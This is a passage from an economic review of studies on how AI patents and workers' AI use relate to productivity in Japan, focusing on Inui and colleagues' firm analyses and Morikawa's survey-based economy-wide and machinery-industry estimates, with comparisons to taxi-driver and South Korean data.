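They also split the firms into thirds within each industry and year, first by number of employees and then by the previous year's productivity.

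| Group of firms | TFP difference with twice the AI patents | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest third | +1.4% | Yes |
| Middle third by size | +0.8% | No |
| Smallest third | -0.7% | No |
| Most productive third | +0.9% | Yes |
| Middle third by productivity | +1.4% | Yes |
| Least productive third | +0.7% | No |

The link is clear only among the largest firms. Few smaller firms have AI patents, and the estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out a gain of 1.4%, so the results do not show that smaller firms gain less.

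Inui and colleagues write in their abstract that the link is more pronounced among firms with higher initial productivity. Their table only partly supports this, since the estimate is largest in the middle third. Ikeuchi and colleagues had also found the largest estimate there, but they found a negative one for the least productive firms, which they thought might be spending more on patenting than they could afford. The negative result does not reappear in the newer study. Taken together, the studies seem to show no clear benefit from developing AI for the least productive firms, and no clear sign that the most productive firms benefit more than average ones.

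### A fall in productivity before the gains?

Firms choose whether to develop AI, so Inui and colleagues tried two more ways to make the comparison fairer. One accounted for the possibility that firms in certain technical fields were both more likely to patent AI and on a different productivity path regardless of AI. They measured how closely each firm's patents resembled those of early AI developers in the mid-1990s, and let similar firms follow their own productivity trend. The coefficient hardly changed, at 0.0139, so the choice of technical field does not explain the result.

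The other method, inverse probability weighting, estimates how likely each firm was to develop AI, given its size, research and patents at the start of the period. It gives more weight to firms that went against the estimate, so a firm that seemed likely to develop AI but never did counts heavily in the comparison group. Using these weights, Inui and colleagues report that productivity falls temporarily around the time a firm starts developing AI and then recovers.

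Inui and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is adjustment costs. Before AI raises productivity, a firm has to reorganise its work, prepare its data and train its staff, which takes time and money but produces nothing to sell. Economists call the resulting dip and rise the productivity J-curve. The second is selection. Firms may turn to AI because their productivity has slipped. It might have recovered anyway, since bad years tend to be followed by better ones, and AI would get credit for the recovery. Inui and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data. They still advise the government not to judge AI investment by its short-term results, which is good advice only if the first explanation is right.

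The evidence for the dip is thin. The negative coefficient of -0.028 is only weakly significant, and the later rise of 0.031 nearly cancels it. TFP is therefore almost unrelated to AI patents after firms start applying for them, and the recovery only returns firms to about where they were. A more serious problem is that a firm has no AI patents before its first application, so its earlier years cannot be used to measure how productivity varies with the number of patents. As the paper defines its variables, the negative coefficient seems to come from firms that had already started by 2000, not from any firm's years before its first application. Separate estimates for each year before and after the first application would be a much better test.

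The selection problem also affects comparisons between workers. In Morikawa's survey of machinery workers, established AI users report larger gains than new ones, which could mean that people get better at using AI over time or that those who gain most started first.

### Staff, subsidiaries and market share

Firms that develop AI have not cut their workforces. In estimates with fixed effects, a doubling of AI patents goes with about 2.7% more employees and about 25% more hours worked by non-regular staff. Inui and colleagues also report that the share of highly skilled workers increases, but their evidence is weak. They measure skill by the share of staff in research and development, which shows no significant change in their main estimates and a barely significant one, of about 0.3 percentage points, in one appendix check. Morikawa's surveys are better evidence of a link between AI and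 skilled staff.

Firms with more AI patents also tend to shed subsidiaries. A doubling of AI patents is associated with a 2.6-percentage-point higher chance that a firm reduces its number of domestic subsidiaries in a given year, a 4.4-point higher chance that it reduces its number of foreign ones, and a lower chance that it adds foreign ones. Inui and colleagues suggest that AI encourages companies to concentrate on their main businesses. But companies under pressure to restructure could equally have been closing subsidiaries and investing in AI at the same time.

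Finally, they looked at whole industries. An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because its better firms win a larger share of the market. To measure the second effect, they subtracted the simple average of firms' productivity in each industry from the sales-weighted average. The difference is larger when the most productive firms also sell the most. It was larger in industries where a higher share of firms had AI patents. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with industry productivity about 0.8% higher through this effect.

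Inui and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helps productive firms take business from weaker ones. But the measure shows how large the productive firms are, not whether AI made them grow. AI patents are much more concentrated in large firms than other patents are, so an industry that already had large, productive leaders would probably have more AI developers too.

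## How much has AI raised productivity in the whole economy?

Morikawa estimates that by late 2025, AI had raised labour productivity in Japan by somewhat more than 1%. He asked workers how much AI helps them, which avoids the need to compare firms. However, he had no record of what the workers produced, so the estimate depends on how well they judge their own work.

### How the estimate works

In his October 2024 survey, Morikawa asked AI users what percentage of their tasks they did with AI (the task share) and how much more efficient AI made those tasks, in percent (the efficiency gain). He multiplied the two for each user. Someone who uses AI for 30% of their tasks, with a gain of 20%, is 6% more productive overall. He then averaged the result over all workers, counting non-users as zero:

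$$\text{Economy-wide effect} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, s_i \, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here s is a worker's task share, e is the efficiency gain, and w is the weight given to that worker, which is 1 for everybody in the simplest version.

Of the 8,269 workers, 688 (8.3%) used AI. On average, they used it for 15.1% of their tasks and reported an efficiency gain of 25.9% on those tasks. Multiplying these two averages gives 3.9%, but the average effect per user was 5.6%, because people who use AI for more of their work also report larger gains. For example, if one worker gains 10% on 5% of tasks and another gains 40% on 25% of tasks, the average gain is 25% and the average share of tasks is 15%, which multiply to about 3.8%. The two workers' actual effects are 0.5% and 10%, which average 5.3%.

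Spreading the 5.6% over all workers, 92% of whom did not use AI, gives an economy-wide effect of 0.46%. This figure counts every worker equally. When Morikawa weighted workers by their hours, the effect rose to 0.50%, and when he weighted them by earnings, which roughly reflect the value of what they produce, it rose to 0.58%. The effect rose because AI use is more common among people who work long hours and among those who earn more. Of workers earning at least 10 million yen a year, 21.2% used AI, compared with 5.3% of those earning less than 5 million.

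Morikawa's preferred estimate for 2024 is that AI raised productivity across the economy by 0.5 to 0.6%. The true figure is probably closer to 0.5%, because his earnings-weighted estimate fell to 0.50% when he corrected for having too many respondents from industries that use AI heavily.

The effect on TFP is smaller, at about 0.3%. Labour accounts for only part of a firm's costs, so Morikawa multiplied the 0.58% by 0.535, the labour share that the American economist Daron Acemoglu used in a similar calculation. Acemoglu expected AI to raise TFP in the United States by less than 0.7% over ten years. Morikawa's estimate implies that Japan had gained nearly half of that by 2024. However, Morikawa had no data on what AI cost, so he could not subtract spending on software and computers from the 0.3%.

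Weighted by earnings, the effect ranged from 1.60% in information and communications to 0.18% in wholesale. In a longer Japanese version of the paper, Morikawa calculates that 93% of the unweighted gap between information and communications and the whole economy came from the number of users. Among people who use AI, the reported benefit varies little by industry, occupation or education.

### New users report smaller gains

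The respondents had also taken part in the 2023 survey, so Morikawa could separate 237 continuing users from 451 who had started during the year. The average effect was 7.9% for continuing users and 4.4% for new ones. He inferred that AI had spread first to the jobs where it helps most and was now reaching jobs where it helps less. If so, each new group of users will add less to productivity than the one before.

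A further 27.8% of workers expected to use AI. If all of them did so and gained as much as existing users, AI's total effect would reach about 2%. If they gained 4.4%, as new users did, the total would be about 1.7%, still more than triple the current effect.

However, the 4.4% figure for new users may rise with practice. Morikawa could not test this in 2024 because the earlier survey had not asked about task shares.

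### Following machinery workers for a year

His July 2026 study of machinery workers does follow the same people's gains over time, using surveys by the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry. The share of workers using AI more than doubled between November 2024 and November 2025, to 34.2%, but the average effect per user fell.

| Averages among AI users | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Continuing users, 2024 | Continuing users, 2025 | New users, 2025 |
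|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | 12.1% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency gain | 21.0% | 18.8% | 21.1% | 25.6% | 14.9% |
| Productivity effect | 4.6% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

The average gain fell to 3.4% because 64% of the 2025 users were new, and they gained an average of only 1.9%. The other 36%, who had kept using AI, gained 6.0%, which was more than before.

Morikawa attributes the pattern to selection, in which people whose work suits AI start using it earlier, and learning, in which users get more out of it with experience. Selection seems to matter more. In 2025, continuing users reported an effect 4.1 points larger than new users did, but only 0.7 points larger than their own in 2024. Their 2024 figure was already 5.3%, far above where new users started, although some of that lead may come from learning before the first survey. People who gave up AI during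 the year had reported an effect of just 1.7%, so the continuing group also excludes many of the least satisfied users.

The evidence for learning is weaker. Morikawa does not report whether the rise from 5.3% to 6.0% is statistically significant, and the figures come from roughly 200 people. AI tools also improved between the surveys, so people could have gained more without getting better at using them.

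The averages also overstate the effect for the typical user. The median effect was 1.0% in both years, and in 2025 only 8.1% of users reported an effect of 10% or more. About three-quarters used AI for no more than a tenth of their tasks.

Across all machinery workers, including those who do not use AI, the estimated effect rose from 0.7% to 1.1%. More than 80% of this increase came from the growing number of users.

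### How solid is the machinery forecast?

Morikawa projects that AI will raise the machinery industry's labour productivity by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year over the next several years. He adds two parts:

- **New users.** Another 18.5% of workers expect to start within five years. If they gain 3.4% each, that adds 0.12 points a year, and if they gain only 1.9%, it adds 0.07 points.
- **Existing users.** If their average effect keeps rising by 0.7 points a year, and they make up 34.2% of workers, that adds about 0.25 points a year.

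The arithmetic is correct, but the larger part of the total generously assumes that everyone who used AI in 2025 improved by 0.7 points. Morikawa observed that improvement only among continuing users, who are 12.3% of the workforce. If only they improved at that rate, they would add about 0.09 points, and the total would be closer to 0.2 points a year.

On the other hand, Morikawa's assumption about new users looks cautious. It implies that fewer than 4% of workers start using AI each year, whereas 21.9% had started in the previous year. The projection could therefore be too high or too low, and he calls it a mechanical calculation from only two surveys.

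It also leaves out research and development (R&D), which 40.4% of AI users in the industry said they used AI for. Machinery firms spend about 20% of their value added on R&D, and Morikawa assumes a 30% return on this spending. If AI raised the return by a fifth, to 36%, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.2 percentage points (20% of 6 points), far more than the gain from saving labour. In the Japanese original of December 2025, he assumed that AI would raise the return by a tenth, which gives 0.6 points.

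Neither assumption is based on evidence about R&D. A fifth is close to the average efficiency gain in the survey, but that gain applies only to the small share of tasks done with AI. If R&D as a whole became 3.4% more effective, matching the average effect per user, the same calculation would give about 0.2 points.

### The estimate for all of Japan

Morikawa estimated AI's effect on the whole economy from the national survey of November 2025, in which 22.3% of workers used AI. According to his February 2026 slides, these workers used it for an average of 15.9% of their tasks, with an average efficiency gain of 24.4% and an average productivity effect of 6.2%. Multiplying 22.3% by 6.2% gives an economy-wide effect of 1.4%, which he describes in his April column as "more than 1%".

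In the column, Morikawa also expects AI to contribute about 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth by saving labour. He estimates that it has recently been contributing roughly 0.2 points a year, so this would speed up growth by only 0.1 points. He adds another 0.1 points for more efficient R&D, and so expects growth to be about 0.2 points faster than before. Productivity has been growing by less than 0.5% a year, so if nothing else changed, it would grow by up to about 0.7%.

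Morikawa's tentative figure of 0.2 points for recent years is the weak point. It spreads the 1.4% gain over several years, but his surveys imply that most of the gain was very recent. His unweighted estimate rose about 0.9 points in thirteen months, from 0.46% in October 2024 to 1.4%. A contribution of 0.3 points would be a sharp slowdown from that pace.

A rise of 0.9 points in about a year is also hard to reconcile with total productivity growth of less than 0.5%. Taken literally, it implies that productivity would have fallen without AI. It seems more likely that workers overstate their gains or that many of the gains have not yet become output, though the change of sample may explain part of the rise.

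The forecasts by other economists that Morikawa lists in his slides vary widely, from less than 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. His own forecast of labour savings is equivalent to about 0.2 points, towards the lower end of that range.

### Can workers judge their own gains?

Asking users directly largely avoids the selection problem in the firm studies, because workers compare their own work with and without AI rather than comparing themselves with less able colleagues. But the question is hard to answer accurately. Few people have timed the same task both ways, and "25% more efficient" could mean a quarter more work per hour or a quarter less time for the same work. People may also overstate the gain by forgetting the time they spend correcting AI's mistakes. On the other hand, the survey misses AI that people use without realising it, for instance in ordinary office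 software, which would understate the gain.

The average efficiency gain of about 25% is plausible. Morikawa's slides cite experiments in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15%. But researchers tend to choose tasks that suit AI, and workers also do many other tasks.

The 5% gain among Japanese taxi drivers shows how a measured gain can shrink over a whole job. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) used the driving records of 520 drivers in Yokohama who had free access to the AI in December 2019. Searches for customers averaged 15.6 minutes with the AI on and 11.7 with it off, because drivers turned it on when customers were scarce. The 5% therefore comes from comparing each driver's searches with and without the AI, after adjusting for district, date and hour. Skilled drivers gained almost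 nothing.

Searching took up 58% of working time, so a 5% shorter search saves about 3% of working time. Drivers used the AI in only 5% of searches, so over the month it saved these drivers as a group no more than about 0.2% of their working time. This calculation uses the same logic as Morikawa's task share, but with the gain measured from records instead of opinions.

Morikawa did not ask in his surveys whether the time workers saved became output. He writes in his column that many workers use the time for tasks they could not have done otherwise, but he infers this from the small share of work that people do with AI.

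Evidence from South Korea gives some reason to doubt that the time workers save with AI has raised output. *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), a Bank of Korea paper by Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), used a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 workers. It found that generative AI cut its users' working time by 3.8%, or about 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week. If workers spent all of that time producing more, output in the economy would rise by about 1.0%, which the paper gives as an upper limit. But the correlation between the time a worker saved and the increase in the amount of work they completed was zero.

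People who saved more time did not report larger increases in output than people who saved less, but this doesn't prove that output failed to rise. The increases are self-reported, and errors in people's answers tend to hide a real link between time saved and output. In the main regression, the margin of error allows for up to about a third of the saved time turning into extra work. The headline of a news report by Kim (2026), *AI cuts work hours but delivers zero productivity gain*, is therefore too strong.

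The link between time saved and extra work was stronger among the self-employed, professionals, younger workers and heavy AI users. Suh, Oh and Yoon suggest that people turn saved time into output when they control their own work and profit from doing more of it. An employee who finishes a report early but must still wait for a manager's approval may produce nothing extra. If Japanese workplaces are similar, a good part of Morikawa's 1.4% is time that firms have not yet used.

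### Robots

The October 2024 survey also asked about robots, including service robots, which do jobs such as delivery, cleaning and care. Some 9.2% of workers said their workplace used industrial or service robots. On average, these workers thought that robots let their workplace do the same work with 21.3% fewer people. Service robots, the newer technology, appeared to save nearly as much labour (19.5%) as industrial robots (22.1%). Multiplying 9.2% by 21.3% gives an economy-wide labour saving of 1.96%, about four times the effect of AI at the time.

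That figure is probably too high, because it was calculated as if the saving applied to all the work in a workplace, and some respondents may have been thinking only of the work that robots do. The same calculation gives a labour saving of 7.4% in the machinery industry. In the machinery survey a month later, workers reported a similar average saving of 19.5%, but Morikawa also asked what share of the work robots did and multiplied the two. The effect on the industry was only 2.3%, even though slightly more workers reported having robots. For the whole economy, Morikawa (2025) later put the effect at 0.9%, weighted by wages.
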